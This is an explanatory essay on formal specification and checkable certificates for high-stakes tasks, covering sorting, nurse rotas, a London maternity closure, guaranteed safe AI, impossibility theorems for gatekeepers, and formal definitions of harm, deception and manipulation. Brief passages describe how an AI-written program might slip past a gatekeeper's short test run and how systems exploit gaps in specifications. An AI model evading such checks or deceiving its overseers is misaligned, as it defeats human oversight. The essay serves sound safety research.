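# Which High-Stakes Tasks Can Be Formally Specified

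## What it takes to specify a task formally

A formal specification states, in mathematics or logic, which results of a task are acceptable. Engineers write formal specifications for microchips, aircraft controllers and timetables, and a computer can then check a proposed result against them without human judgment. Many other tasks, such as making good foreign policy, have no formal specification. The difference matters more now that AI systems produce results that people struggle to judge. If a small, trusted program can check a result, people can use the result without trusting the system that produced it.

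### Checking a result without trusting its maker

Sorting a list of numbers is a small example. *Program Correctness through Self-Certification*, an article on programs that supply evidence for their results, specifies the task in two clauses. For an input list a and an output list b, both of length N, b must be a rearrangement of a, and b(i) ≤ b(i+1) for every i from 1 to N − 1. Any output that meets both clauses is correct, even if the program that produced it is badly written.

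One pass through the list is enough to check the second clause, that the numbers are in order. The first clause, that the output holds the same numbers as the input, is harder to check because comparing two lists in different orders takes about as much work as sorting them. So the sorting program also reports the input position of each number in the output. If the input is 3, 1, 2 and the output is 1, 2, 3, the positions are 2, 3, 1. These positions are a certificate, meaning data that let someone confirm a claim about a result without repeating the search for it. A checker, the small trusted program that accepts or rejects results against the specification, looks up each position, compares the numbers and makes sure that no position occurs twice. This takes time proportional to the length of the list.

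*Certifying Algorithms* (McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues, 2010) counts more than 100 algorithms that work this way. Some certificates prove that no solution exists. Suppose a host wants to seat guests at two tables so that no two enemies share a table. If a seating plan exists, it is the certificate. Otherwise, the certificate is a ring with an odd number of guests, each an enemy of the next. Alternating tables around such a ring always puts two enemies together. The host can check the ring without knowing how the program found it, or why one must exist whenever no seating plan does.

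In *Proof-Carrying Code*, Necula applied the idea to software from strangers. The computer's owner publishes a safety policy, the stranger attaches a proof that the program obeys it, and the owner runs a simple validator on the proof. The owner has to trust only the validator and the policy. If someone tampers with the program on the way, either validation fails or the altered program still obeys the policy. The trusted part can be small. *A Trustworthy Proof Checker* describes one with under 2,700 lines of code.

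The same reasoning applies when the stranger is an AI system. It may be far more capable than the people who wrote the checker, and its aims may be unclear, but neither fact affects whether two numbers match. The check protects only against what the specification rules out.

### Outputs, outcomes and partial specifications

Sorting a list only requires producing the right output, but most consequential tasks produce a command, a plan or a piece of advice, and people care about its effects. Take a pump that feeds a drug into a patient's vein. "The pump never receives a command above 5 millilitres an hour" is a property of outputs, which a checker can verify by reading the commands alone. Checking a property of outcomes, such as "the drug never reaches a toxic level in the patient's blood", also requires a world model, a mathematical description of how an output changes the part of the world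 that matters to the task. For the pump, the model must describe how fast this patient's body clears the drug.

The dose rule, "never exceed this dose", is also only a limited safety property. It excludes one kind of bad result, so a pump that delivers nothing satisfies it. A full specification would also state what the treatment has to achieve, but limited properties are usually much easier to write. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) lists DNA synthesisers that provably cannot make certain pathogens among the easier targets. For an AI that diagnoses illness, the paper's specification calls for "precise and effective treatment recommendations", a requirement not yet expressed in mathematics.

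### Three questions to put to a task

Three questions decide whether a checker can stand in for trust in the maker.

1. Can people write down the acceptable results in advance, so that nobody has to exercise judgment when a result arrives?
2. Is there a trustworthy model that leads from the output to the outcome? Where only the output matters, this is trivially so.
3. Is the check affordable?

The third question is easy to underrate. *Program Correctness through Self-Certification* cites a compiler optimisation of 1,000 lines whose correctness proof ran to 10,000 lines and took an expert more than a year. Exhaustive search is also difficult, because a system of 50 parts, each with two states, can have over a quadrillion states. Dalrymple and colleagues expect AI to take over much of the work of finding proofs, but that would not help with the first question.

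### A weekly nurse rota

Hospitals have to decide every week which nurse works which shift. Ceschia, Dang and colleagues (2015), in *Second International Nurse Rostering Competition (INRC-II)*, turned the task into a contest between scheduling programs, and so had to write down precisely what counts as a valid rota. Their hard rules are these:

- no nurse works more than one shift a day;
- every shift has at least the minimum number of nurses for each skill;
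- no nurse works a forbidden sequence, such as an early shift the day after a late one;
- nobody fills a role without the skill for it.

Other versions of the problem state the rest period directly. *Roster Evaluation Based on Classifiers for the Nurse Rostering Problem* (2018) lists a minimum gap between shifts, for example 12 hours.

Each rule becomes a line of arithmetic. Let x(n, d, s, k) be 1 if nurse n works shift s on day d in role k, and 0 otherwise. The cover rule requires that, for every day, shift and role, the sum of x over all nurses be at least the required minimum R(d, s, k). Soft rules, which may be broken, carry penalty points: 10 for a shift that a nurse had asked not to work, 30 for each nurse short of the ideal number, and 30 for splitting a weekend that a nurse should work in full or not at all. For one sample four-week rota, the organisers' checker reports no breach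 of any hard rule and a total penalty of 1,695 points, of which 70 come from unwanted shifts.

The rota passes all three questions. Someone once had to judge that being one nurse short of the ideal is as bad as three unwanted shifts, but those numbers are now in the file, so nobody has to judge again. The world model is nearly trivial because the rules concern the rota itself. Checking a rota also takes little computation, since even the largest contest cases cover 120 nurses for eight weeks, or 6,720 nurse-days. A hospital can therefore accept a rota on the same terms whether it comes from an old program, a new AI or a head nurse working by hand. Proving that no better rota exists is much harder and needs a different kind of certificate.

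### Whether to close a maternity ward

In March 2025 North Central London ICB, the health service board that plans care for five London boroughs, agreed to eventually close the maternity unit at the Royal Free Hospital and keep four others. It had considered four options, each of which would have closed a different unit.

Large parts of that decision can be stated as exact rules. North Central London ICB's *Maternity and Neonatal PCBC* (2023), the business case it prepared before consulting the public, splits the area into blocks of 1,000 to 2,000 residents. It assigns everyone in a block to the nearest open unit by travel time, unless over 80% of them already choose one farther away, in which case it assigns them all there. Anyone with the data can rerun the rule. Under this rule, closing Barnet would move a projected 2,414 deliveries a year out of the area, closing the Royal Free 1,034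 and closing the Whittington 430. Staffing follows from published standards: a labour ward with fewer than 4,000 deliveries a year needs a consultant present for 84 hours a week, and one with 5,000 to 6,000 needs 168 hours. Budget limits are simpler still. North Central London ICB announced £67 million of capital investment, and Stewart and Mansuralli (2026), in *North Central London Start Well programme*, reported that the programme was still within the financial limits of the 2025 decision, which can be checked by comparing figures.

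Then a panel of clinicians turned the figures into marks from "++" to "- -", but the marks did not follow strictly from the figures. On patients leaving the area, the panel gave closing the Royal Free a better mark than closing the Whittington, although in the model it sent more than twice as many deliveries out of the area. The panel's reason was that hospitals to the west had room and the one to the east would struggle. On consultant hours, the printed scale puts increases of 114.5 and 128.5 hours a week in the same band, yet the panel gave them different marks, which a checker would have rejected. The clinicians may well have had a reason, but it is not in the scale. They also declined to use ensuite bathrooms as a stand-in for patients' experience, and the staff survey was left out because it had so many questions that it was hard to choose a single score.

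The Royal College of Midwives (2024), the midwives' trade union, opposed the closure. By its own calculations, women near the Royal Free would need 32 minutes by public transport to reach the next unit instead of 22. But its main objection was that the plan gave heavy weight to the care of newborns and too little to critically ill mothers, for whom the Royal Free has intensive care, cardiac and dialysis services on site. North Central London ICB also heard that the closure might affect the Orthodox Jewish community more than others. In *Review of North Central London’s Start Well maternity and neonatal care*, Gainsbury, Oung and colleagues (2025) assessed the plan against six tests set by the Mayor of London, which include inequalities and public involvement as well as capacity and finance. There is no agreed way to weigh ten minutes of travel against having a cardiac unit on site.

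People can impose a formal specification by agreeing on criteria and weights. The Scottish Government's *Maternity and neonatal services* does this for choosing which three of Scotland's eight neonatal intensive care units should remain. A checker can confirm the weighted sum, but choosing the weights still takes judgment. So does setting the rota's penalty points, but a slightly wrong penalty for a split weekend does little damage and the hospital can change it next month, whereas the weights for the ward are what people are arguing about.

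More facts would narrow the argument but not end it. *Spatial Access Matters*, a study of maternity closures in Portugal, records experts who thought care had become safer and mothers who saw no clinical benefit and felt worse off. The same dispute arose across England in October 2026. According to Patient Safety Learning's *Up to 20 maternity units in England may have to shut* (2026), a director of the NHS Alliance warned that units must close to keep mothers and babies safe. Morgan (2026), an MP, argues in reply in *Keep births off the B-road* that rural closures would put mothers and babies at risk.

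The central part of the ward closure decision therefore fails the first question, and the decision may not pass the second wherever the model has to predict what families will do. Formalizability is a matter of degree, and it describes parts of tasks more than whole tasks. The closure decision includes a travel-time calculation that a checker could already do, and the rota depends on a minimum staffing level that somebody had to choose. For any high-stakes task, it is worth finding out which parts a checker can handle and whether the worst harm would come from the rest.

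### The specification gap and the model gap

A result can pass every check and still be bad. One reason is the specification gap, the difference between what the specification states and what people wanted. If the sorting specification lacked its first clause, a program could answer 0, 0, 0 to the input 3, 1, 2 and pass, because nothing in that output decreases. Nobody would write such a program on purpose, but a powerful system that searches for whatever passes may well find the equivalent. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that a stand-in for a vague idea such as "harm" can track that idea well in ordinary conditions but diverge from it once a system optimises for the stand-in.

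The other reason is the model gap, the difference between the world model and the world. The Royal College of Midwives reports that when maternity services closed at Chase Farm Hospital in north London, the forecast of where patients would go proved inaccurate, and neighbouring units came under such pressure that they sometimes suspended services. Even a valid proof that no ward would overflow could have failed in practice if it relied on that forecast. The union says the newer model has a similar problem, because families also consider inspection ratings, word of mouth and parking.

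Uncertainty about whether a world model is accurate can sometimes be expressed as a number. In a simple case from Dalrymple and colleagues, the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each of n steps, so a plan proved safe in the model is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With a one-in-a-thousand chance of error per step, the guaranteed probability falls to about 37% after a thousand steps. Another remedy is a sound overapproximation, a world model that allows everything that can happen in reality and possibly more, so that whatever holds in the model also holds in the world. The extra possibilities can make a guarantee much harder to meet. For example, if the model lets every family choose any of the remaining maternity units, a guarantee against overflow requires each unit to have room for every birth.

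### Guaranteed safe AI

The guaranteed safe AI (GS AI) research programme would make these ideas the basis for trusting powerful AI systems. Dalrymple and colleagues define a GS AI system as one with a quantitative safety guarantee built from three components. A world model describes how the AI affects its surroundings, a safety specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier supplies evidence that the AI meets the specification relative to the model. The evidence may be a proof or an upper limit on the probability of failure. The world model must cover every future effect that bears on the specification, and should overapproximate where feasible. Dalrymple and colleagues grade versions of each component by how much assurance they would give. Researchers disagree about how much dangerous activity the approach could ever cover.

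*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) describes formal verification as a complete guarantee, but only under stated assumptions, and says current methods cannot give strong assurance about how frontier AI systems behave. Checking a single output is a weaker requirement than assuring a whole system's behavior. In the GS AI scheme, a guarantee can apply to one output even when nobody understands the system that produced it.

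## What logic and complexity theory say can be checked

Some true claims about programs have no certificate, and others have only certificates that are too long to check. Logicians and complexity theorists worked out much of this before modern AI existed. Recent papers apply their theorems to AI safety, sometimes too broadly.

### Rice's theorem and programs built for checking

*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) uses a one-line program to show how hard the rule "never open the safe" can be to check. The program goes through the even numbers from 4 upwards and opens the safe if it reaches one that is not the sum of two primes. It obeys the rule if and only if every such number is the sum of two primes, which is Goldbach's conjecture, a famous open problem. Nobody has found an exception below 4 × 10¹⁸, so a test run of any practical length would find nothing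 wrong. Certifying that the program is safe would amount to proving the conjecture.

Mathematicians may settle Goldbach's conjecture one day, but the example works with any other computation in its place. For any program M, we can write a new program that runs M in a sealed simulation and then opens the safe. The new program is safe exactly when M never stops. So a method that could judge the safety of every program could also tell whether any given program stops. No method can do that, because someone could write a program that applies the method to its own code and then does the opposite of what the method predicts.

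Rice's theorem, from 1953, generalises the point. It covers any property that depends only on a program's behaviour, meaning which outputs it gives for which inputs, and that some programs have and others lack. No algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether it has such a property. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) concludes that no algorithm can decide such a property for every AI able to carry out any computation. It also notes that the theorem does not cover properties of a program's description, such as having at most 100 states, which a checker can read off.

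The theorem does not show that any particular program is uncheckable, so the standard reply is that people need to verify only programs designed to be verified, not arbitrary ones. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024) makes this case for AI models and proposes building models that always halt, so that questions about their behaviour become decidable. Decidable questions can still take a lot of computation to answer. Ordinary feed-forward neural networks always halt, but according to *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026), Agarwal has shown that deciding whether one satisfies an alignment property on all its inputs is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case.

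*On Controllability of AI* (2020) accepts the reply in theory but doubts that it will matter in practice. It estimates at most a 9% chance that the first general AI will be designed for safety from the ground up, based on the number of people at a conference's safety workshop and the assumption that safety researchers are ten times as productive as other researchers. This estimate is crude because it treats the design of the first general AI as a lottery among researchers. The objection also applies mainly to verifying the AI itself. A gatekeeper is a component that lets an AI's output take effect only after the output's certificate passes a check, so its requirements apply to the output rather than the AI. People can require an AI not designed for verification to submit programs with proofs attached, as in Necula's proof-carrying code.

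### How long a certificate has to be

In the problem of seating enemies at two tables, both possible answers have short certificates. A seating plan shows that the guests can be seated, and an odd ring of enemies shows that they can't. With three tables, a plan is still a short certificate, since the host only has to check that no two enemies share a table. But nobody knows a kind of certificate that is short for every guest list without a valid plan.

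The three-table problem is equivalent to colouring a network with three colours. *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a post on Computational Complexity, a blog by the computer scientists Lance Fortnow and Bill Gasarch, counts three-colouring among tens of thousands of problems related so that a fast method for any one would give a fast method for all.

Complexity theorists sort such questions by their certificates. A yes-or-no question is in the class NP if every "yes" has a certificate that a computer can check in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's size. It is in coNP if every "no" has such a certificate. "Can these guests sit at three tables?" is in NP. If NP and coNP differ, as most complexity theorists expect, no certificate format can guarantee a polynomial-length proof for every guest list that can't be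 seated. Nobody has proved that they differ, and a proof would also settle the P versus NP problem, the question of whether computers can find solutions quickly whenever they can check them quickly. Fortnow does not expect to see that settled in his lifetime.

Proving that a solution is the best one is a problem of the same kind. The nurse rota with 1,695 penalty points is its own certificate of feasibility, but proving it optimal requires showing that every other valid rota scores at least 1,695. A brute-force certificate would list all the other rotas and be exponentially long. No short certificate is known for scheduling in general, though some cases are much easier. A valid rota with no penalty points is obviously optimal, and linear programming problems always have short certificates of optimality.

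In October 2026, AI systems proved that some of these proofs can be shorter than most experts had assumed. The 3-SAT problem asks whether some assignment of true and false to n variables meets a list of conditions, each involving three variables. Under the exponential time hypothesis, any method for solving it takes at least 2ᶜⁿ steps for some fixed c above zero. OpenAI refuted the hypothesis, as did Anthropic's *A 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), and both companies supplied proofs in Lean, a proof assistant that checks each step by computer. When a 3-SAT problem has no solution, the full record of such an algorithm's run is a proof of that fact, and its length is subexponential.

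OpenAI's algorithm saves little time. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) gives the algorithm's running time as about 2 to the power n × (log log n)/√(log n), ignoring constants. With base-2 logarithms, the factor multiplying n is still close to 1 when n is a million. The algorithm also doesn't speed up the travelling salesman problem, where the best methods still take roughly 2ⁿ steps for n cities.

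All these results concern the worst case. As Fortnow points out, P and NP could differ even if existing solvers handle every problem people care about. The known complexity of individual problems also changes. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) lists a polynomial-time method for a version of scheduling on three identical machines, and a record of that method's run would serve as a short certificate that a schedule is optimal.

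### Strategies that must answer every reply

An opponent also makes certificates longer, because a winning strategy must include a move for every possible sequence of replies. Suppose a player makes ten moves and the opponent answers each with one of two replies. The strategy has to name one first move, a second move for each of the two replies, a third for each of the four sequences of replies, and so on, for a total of 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 512 = 1,023 moves. With twenty moves the total is 1,048,575, while a twenty-step plan with no opponent has twenty entries.

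Only the explicit tree has to grow like this. In the game where two players take turns removing one, two or three matches and whoever takes the last match wins, the rule "leave a multiple of four" covers every reply, however large the pile. If a game has a modest number of positions, a table with one move per position can be enough. But a compact rule helps a checker only if someone can also prove that it works against every reply, and no general method is known for keeping those proofs short. Deciding who wins a game of limited length is typically complete for PSPACE, the class of questions a computer can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. PSPACE contains both NP and coNP. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* notes that a standard form of hardware and software verification, which checks a system against rules about the order of events, is also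 PSPACE-complete.

Even perfectly specified claims can take very different amounts of work to check. Suppose a hospital's IT team has an exact model of its network and wants to install security updates overnight. A checker can confirm that a plan finishes by 6 a.m. by reading it. Confirming that no other plan finishes sooner requires an argument that covers every alternative, and confirming that patient records stay protected through twenty rounds of attack requires a response to everything the attacker might do.

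The team usually doesn't need to prove that its plan is optimal, because a plan that finishes by six is good enough. Leaving out some of the attacker's options is riskier, since a capable attacker will look for the ones the team omitted.

### Two impossibility theorems from 2026

Pérez-Acle imagines an AI that submits programs to a gatekeeper with two rulebooks, one for programs it may run and one for programs it must refuse. The theorem rests on these assumptions:

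- the programs can express any computation, with no limit on time or memory;
- the rules judge only what a program visibly does;
- every verdict needs a finite certificate, of any length, that a checker can test in finite time.

Under these assumptions, no pair of rulebooks sorts every program correctly, even for very simple rules. For "never open the safe", every violation has a certificate, which is the number of steps after which the safe opens, but no rulebook can certify exactly the safe programs. Two other rules are harder to check. One requires that a program's published report not depend on a secret, and the other requires that the program eventually answer every request. For either rule, no rulebook can certify exactly the programs that comply, and none can certify exactly those that break it.

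The proof reuses the program that runs M in a sealed simulation and then opens the safe. If a rulebook had a certificate for every safe program and for no unsafe one, someone could run M while searching for a certificate for this program. Either M would stop or the search would find a certificate, so this method would determine whether M stops for every program M, which no method can do. Pérez-Acle handles the other two rules with similar constructions.

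A separate result shows how to build a safe program that a given sound rulebook cannot certify. A rulebook is sound if it never certifies an unsafe program. The program searches for a certificate, valid under that rulebook, that the program itself is safe, and opens the safe if it finds one. If such a certificate existed, the program would find it and open the safe, so the rulebook would have certified an unsafe program. Since the rulebook is sound, no such certificate exists, and the program is safe because it searches forever without opening the safe. The program is only slightly longer than the rulebook's checker, so extending the rulebook produces a new uncertified safe program about as long as the extended checker.

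A time limit makes the question decidable, because the gatekeeper can run the program in isolation until time is up. But Pérez-Acle proves that any checker that is always right must spend roughly the whole time limit on some programs. Finite memory does not solve this problem either, because a machine with m bits of memory has 2ᵐ possible states.

None of this prevents a gatekeeper from blocking every unsafe program, if it may also reject some safe ones. It needs a checkable list that includes every program it must run and no unsafe ones, and whether the list includes any other safe programs is optional. It can leave out the self-referential program, which nobody needs to run. The eBPF verifier, which screens small programs before they run inside an operating system's kernel, already works this way and rejects whatever it cannot prove safe.

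The main drawback is that the gatekeeper rejects useful programs, and the theorem does not determine how many. Pérez-Acle's simulations give a rough idea for toy programs. Among all 483,641 valid programs of one to four instructions, sound methods certified 98.2% as safe. A much cruder test, which admits a system only if the forbidden operation appears nowhere in it, accepted 71.9% of the safe systems with three states but only 47.3% of those with five.

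Pérez-Acle also tried running programs for a while and approving those that had done nothing wrong. On 2.2 million random programs, a run of 128 steps caught every known violation. But when the simulation generated a program to defeat each checker, every checker that stopped before the time limit misjudged its program. A program that an AI writes to get past a gatekeeper is more like these than like a random one. If it were unsafe, it could still pass a short test run, but a gatekeeper that demands a sound proof of safety would reject it.

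Hasan (2026), in *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, claims a limit on checking single outputs, which would be a more serious problem for gatekeepers. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string is the length of the shortest program that prints it, so a random-looking string has high complexity. Hasan encodes an input, an AI's output and a policy as one string, and assumes that a sizeable fraction of strings comply with the policy, which implies that some compliant strings are highly complex. The verifier can be any sound formal theory whose proofs a computer can list.

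The theorem is that, for all sufficiently large n, the verifier cannot prove any statement of the form "x complies with the policy and has complexity above n". If it could, a short program could search through all proofs until it found one of this form, then print that x. The program needs only a fixed number of digits plus about log n more to store n, and for large n this total is less than n. So x would have complexity below n, and the proved statement would be false.

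This does not support Hasan's conclusion that no fixed verifier can certify all compliant outputs of high complexity. The argument rules out proving that x is complex, which a gatekeeper does not need to do. Suppose the policy requires only that an output, written in binary, begin with 0. Half of all outputs comply, and most of these are about as complex as strings of their length can be, but a checker can certify each one by reading its first digit. Whenever a program can test compliance in finite time, the theorem places no limit on a gatekeeper, even one that must accept every compliant output.

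Hasan recommends attaching a proof to each output, which is sensible for other reasons. But Hasan defines certification as the existence of a proof, so if some outputs were uncertifiable, they would have no proof to attach.

### Whether the specification says what people meant

All these theorems take the specification as given, so they cannot help with the specification gap. For example, the forbidden operation in Pérez-Acle's model is "a specified event, not a model of harm".

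The same problem arises in pure mathematics, where specifications are most exact. After OpenAI released a large collection of AI-written mathematics in October 2026, Computational Complexity's *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts* (2026) pointed out that someone can make a mistake when translating a theorem into Lean. Lean may then correctly verify a proof of a different theorem than the one intended. To prove the translation faithful, mathematicians would need a second formal statement of what they meant, and someone would still have to judge whether that statement was right.

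## Mathematical definitions of harm, deception and manipulation

A hospital can write down what makes a nurse rota valid, but nobody has written a comparable rule for what a chatbot should tell a man who asks whether to put his savings into a friend's restaurant. Dalrymple and colleagues consider two ways to specify a similar case, a chatbot that must never give "harmful" advice. The first forbids advice that would in fact do harm. This requires a very detailed world model, which for the restaurant would have to cover the local trade, the friend's competence and what the man would otherwise do with the money. The second forbids advice that the chatbot "believes" to be harmful, which requires a reliable way to extract beliefs from a system whose workings nobody understands. Both also need an exact definition of "harm", a word whose edge cases people dispute.

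Researchers have proposed exact definitions of harm and deception, and economists have an exact model of persuasion. Manipulation has no agreed definition, though researchers have listed its elements.

### Harm compared with what

*Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) describes a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the rest. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. Both treatments have an 80% survival rate, so a measure that counts only survivors rates them equally. Doctors prefer treatment 1 because it never kills anyone who would have lived without it.

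The definition that Richens and colleagues propose compares what happened with what would have happened under a default action. The harm is the amount by which the person would have been better off under the default, averaged over the outcomes the default might have had. Outcomes that would have been no better count as zero. In symbols, for an action a in circumstances x with outcome y:

h(a, x, y) = Σ P(y\* | a, x, y) × max(0, U(ā, x, y\*) − U(a, x, y))

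Here ā is the default action, U measures how good a result is for the person, and P(y\* | a, x, y) is the probability that the default would have led to outcome y\*, given what actually happened. The sum runs over all possible y\*.

If survival counts as 1 and death as 0, the expected harm is the probability that a patient dies who would have lived under the default. In the paper's model, half of all patients would recover untreated and, independently, 20% are allergic to treatment 2. Compared with no treatment, treatment 2 therefore has an expected harm of 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1, or 10 patients in 100, while treatment 1 has an expected harm of 0.

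A clinical trial could not produce the figure of 10, because no patient is both treated and untreated. The trial would show 50% survival without treatment and 80% with treatment 2. Those results are consistent with anywhere from 0 to 20 patients harmed per 100, depending on how many of the allergic patients would have recovered on their own. The figure of 10 assumes that the allergy is independent of whether a patient would recover untreated. A cautious checker could assume 20, but would then reject some treatments that harm nobody.

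A well-chosen score cannot replace the causal model either. Richens and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, any score that depends only on actions, circumstances and outcomes will favour needlessly harmful actions after some change in how actions lead to outcomes, even if the system retrains after the change. Users' ratings of a chatbot's advice are a score of this kind.

Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, replace the default action with a default utility d, the level of well-being that a person could reasonably expect. An action x that led to outcome o harmed the person if two conditions hold:

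- u(o) < d, meaning that the person ended up below the default;
- for some alternative action x′ and some better outcome o′, doing x rather than x′ caused o rather than o′.

"Caused" has a technical meaning here. It is enough that switching to x′ would have produced o′ with some other facts held as they actually were. This matters for the 10 patients in 100 who die from treatment 2 but would have died from the disease anyway. Richens and colleagues don't count these patients as harmed in their basic formula, although they also offer a version that follows only selected causal paths. The causal definition can count them if the model lists death from the drug and death from the disease as separate events. If we hold fixed the fact that the disease did not kill these patients, they would have lived without the drug, so the drug harmed them.

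The same imaginary patients give very different totals as the baseline changes:

| Definition and baseline | Harmed per 100 given treatment 1 | Harmed per 100 given treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual, default action is no treatment | 0 | 10 |
| Counterfactual, default action is treatment 1 | 0 | 16 |
| Counterfactual, default action is treatment 2 | 16 | 0 |
| Causal, default utility is survival, only alternative is no treatment | 0 | 20 |
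| Causal, default utility is survival, both treatments available | at least 16 | 20 |
| Causal, default utility is death | 0 | 0 |

Each group has a counterexample to the other's definition. Beckers and colleagues describe a doctor who follows the guidelines and prescribes a drug, to which the patient has a rare and terrible reaction. If following the guidelines is the default action, the doctor does no harm under the counterfactual definition. Richens and colleagues reply that a default is only a point of comparison, and that the right comparison here is with no treatment. In their example, an officer leaves a soldier to drown. One sniper will shoot the soldier if the officer attempts a rescue, and another will shoot him if the officer does not. The soldier dies whatever the officer does, yet this can count as harm by the officer under the causal definition, which allows one to hold fixed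 the fact that the first sniper never fired.

Neither group claims to have a rule for choosing the baseline. Richens and colleagues leave the choice to whoever asks the question. Beckers and colleagues regard the freedom to choose as a strength, and give the example of a diner who leaves no tip. This harms the waiter in the United States, where waiters depend on tips, but not in European countries where nobody expects a tip, even though the causal model is identical.

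Deciding whether harm occurred under the causal definition can also take a lot of computation, because the problem is at least as hard as any in NP or coNP. Beckers and colleagues expect real models to be small enough for a computer to try every possibility, but Richens and colleagues point out that even a simple model of drug doses has infinitely many possibilities.

The definitions are usable where people agree on a baseline and have good data. Richens and colleagues applied their definition of harm to a dose-response model of the antipsychotic aripiprazole, fitted to data from randomised trials, with no drug as the baseline. A dose somewhat lower than the most effective one reduced expected harm by 90% and benefit by only 2%. *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (2024) deals with software that narrows an expert's choice to a few candidate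 answers. The natural baseline is the expert working alone, so harm occurs only when the expert would have been right without help. The user sets a limit on average harm, and the method searches for settings that stay below it.

Advice about savings has no such baseline. If the man would have invested anyway, a chatbot that encourages him does no harm compared with one that stays silent, but may do a lot of harm compared with a financial adviser who would have talked him out of it.

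### Deception as a pattern of behaviour

Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, use a definition that Ward, Everitt, Toni and Belardinelli developed for structural causal games, which are diagrams of who observes, decides and gains what. A speaker S deceives a listener T about a claim if:

- S intentionally causes T's decision;
- T believes the claim and it is false;
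- S does not believe the claim.

The definition describes belief and intention in terms of behaviour alone. An agent believes a claim if it acts as though it had observed the claim to be true, and would have acted differently had it observed the claim to be false. An agent intends an outcome if that outcome is its reason for choosing one policy over another. Roughly, the agent would be willing to switch to the other policy if the outcome were guaranteed anyway.

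Sahbane and colleagues illustrate this with an army that is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise. The enemy doesn't know which, but it sees whether the army defends or retreats, and it wants to attack only a weak army. The army gains 2 points if the enemy doesn't attack and 1 point for defending when strong or retreating when weak. A weak army that retreats is attacked and scores 1. If it defends, the enemy takes it for strong and doesn't attack, so it scores 2. The army therefore always defends, and the enemy attacks only if it sees a retreat.

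When the army is weak, this meets all three conditions. The enemy has a false belief, because it acts as it would if it had seen a strong army, but would attack if it had seen a weak one. The army intends to prevent the attack, because a weak army would rather retreat if the enemy were certain to hold back. The army doesn't believe that it is strong, because it would defend no matter what it had observed about itself.

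This definition partly avoids the problem of extracting a chatbot's beliefs. Researchers can rerun a chatbot with different information and see whether its answer changes. They can't rerun the man's decision about his savings, so they need a model of what he would have done had he known the truth.

For small games, Sahbane and colleagues wrote a checker that tries every possible situation to determine whether a policy deceives. They used it during training to reject deceptive policies, and in two toy games the speaker learned the best honest policy. A rival method trained the speaker as if it could not affect the listener. That worked in the army game but failed in a game where the speaker could score only by telling the listener which number to bet on. An adviser is useless if it is forbidden to influence anyone, so a rule for advice has to distinguish honest from dishonest influence. The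 exhaustive check is practical only because the games are tiny, with one move each and a listener whose strategy never changes.

Other definitions of deception don't require intention. *AI Deception* (2025) defines it as signals from a system that systematically induce false beliefs and so change the receiver's actions in the system's favour. Checking for this requires less information about the speaker but just as much about the listener. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) argues that such definitions are too coarse to explain why a model said something false. A language model may repeat a common misconception because training made those words likely, not because they mislead. This distinction matters less for a gatekeeper than for repairing the model, since the man can lose his savings either way.

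### The ingredients of manipulation

Manipulation is harder to define than deception because it doesn't require a false belief. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, give the example of someone who tries to keep you off a plane by telling you about real recent crashes. They propose basing a definition on incentives, intent, covertness and harm.

Incentives come closest to having a mathematical definition. Engineers can draw a diagram of how a system's actions affect its training reward. The system has an incentive to change a person's beliefs if some path from its actions to its reward runs through those beliefs. A program could check a finished diagram for such paths, although choosing what goes into the diagram takes judgment. But a maths tutor whose reward depends on what students learn has the same incentive, and needs it to be useful.

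Carroll and colleagues say that a system has intent if people can understand it as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective. Researchers have no agreed way to measure this. Lawyers also have to decide whose intent should count. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) suggests using the designer's, the product's or the user's intent, or else relying on the effects that someone could have foreseen.

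Covertness is the degree to which people are unaware of how a system is trying to change them. Asking people whether they noticed is unreliable, because the question itself can prompt them to say they did. Covertness also misses some kinds of manipulation. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) points out that a guilt trip can be manipulative even when it is completely open.

Defining harm again requires a baseline. To judge whether a recommender system has damaged someone's political views, we would have to know how those views would have developed without it. Carroll and colleagues ask whether "without it" means a random feed, posts in chronological order, a competitor's recommendations, or no platform at all.

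*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) uses a simpler definition, under which a system manipulates a user if it covertly steers them toward an objective hidden from them. It measures the effect by how far the user's beliefs shift. Good advice also shifts beliefs, so this measure detects influence rather than manipulation specifically. To distinguish the two, a checker facing an unfamiliar system would have to determine for itself whether the system has a hidden objective.

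### Persuasion without lies

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) models a speaker who can't lie. In its example, a prosecutor wants a judge to convict. The judge considers convicting an innocent defendant and acquitting a guilty one equally bad, so she convicts if guilt is at least 50% likely. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The prosecutor decides how to investigate and must report the result honestly.

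With no investigation, the judge acquits everyone. If the investigation always reveals the truth, she convicts 30%. The prosecutor gets the most convictions from an investigation that always points to guilt when the defendant is guilty, and points to guilt with probability 3/7 when the defendant is innocent. Of 100 defendants, it implicates all 30 who are guilty and 30 of the 70 who are innocent. An implicated defendant is therefore guilty with probability exactly 50%, and the judge convicts all 60. She knows how and why the prosecutor designed the investigation, but she can't do better with the evidence she has.

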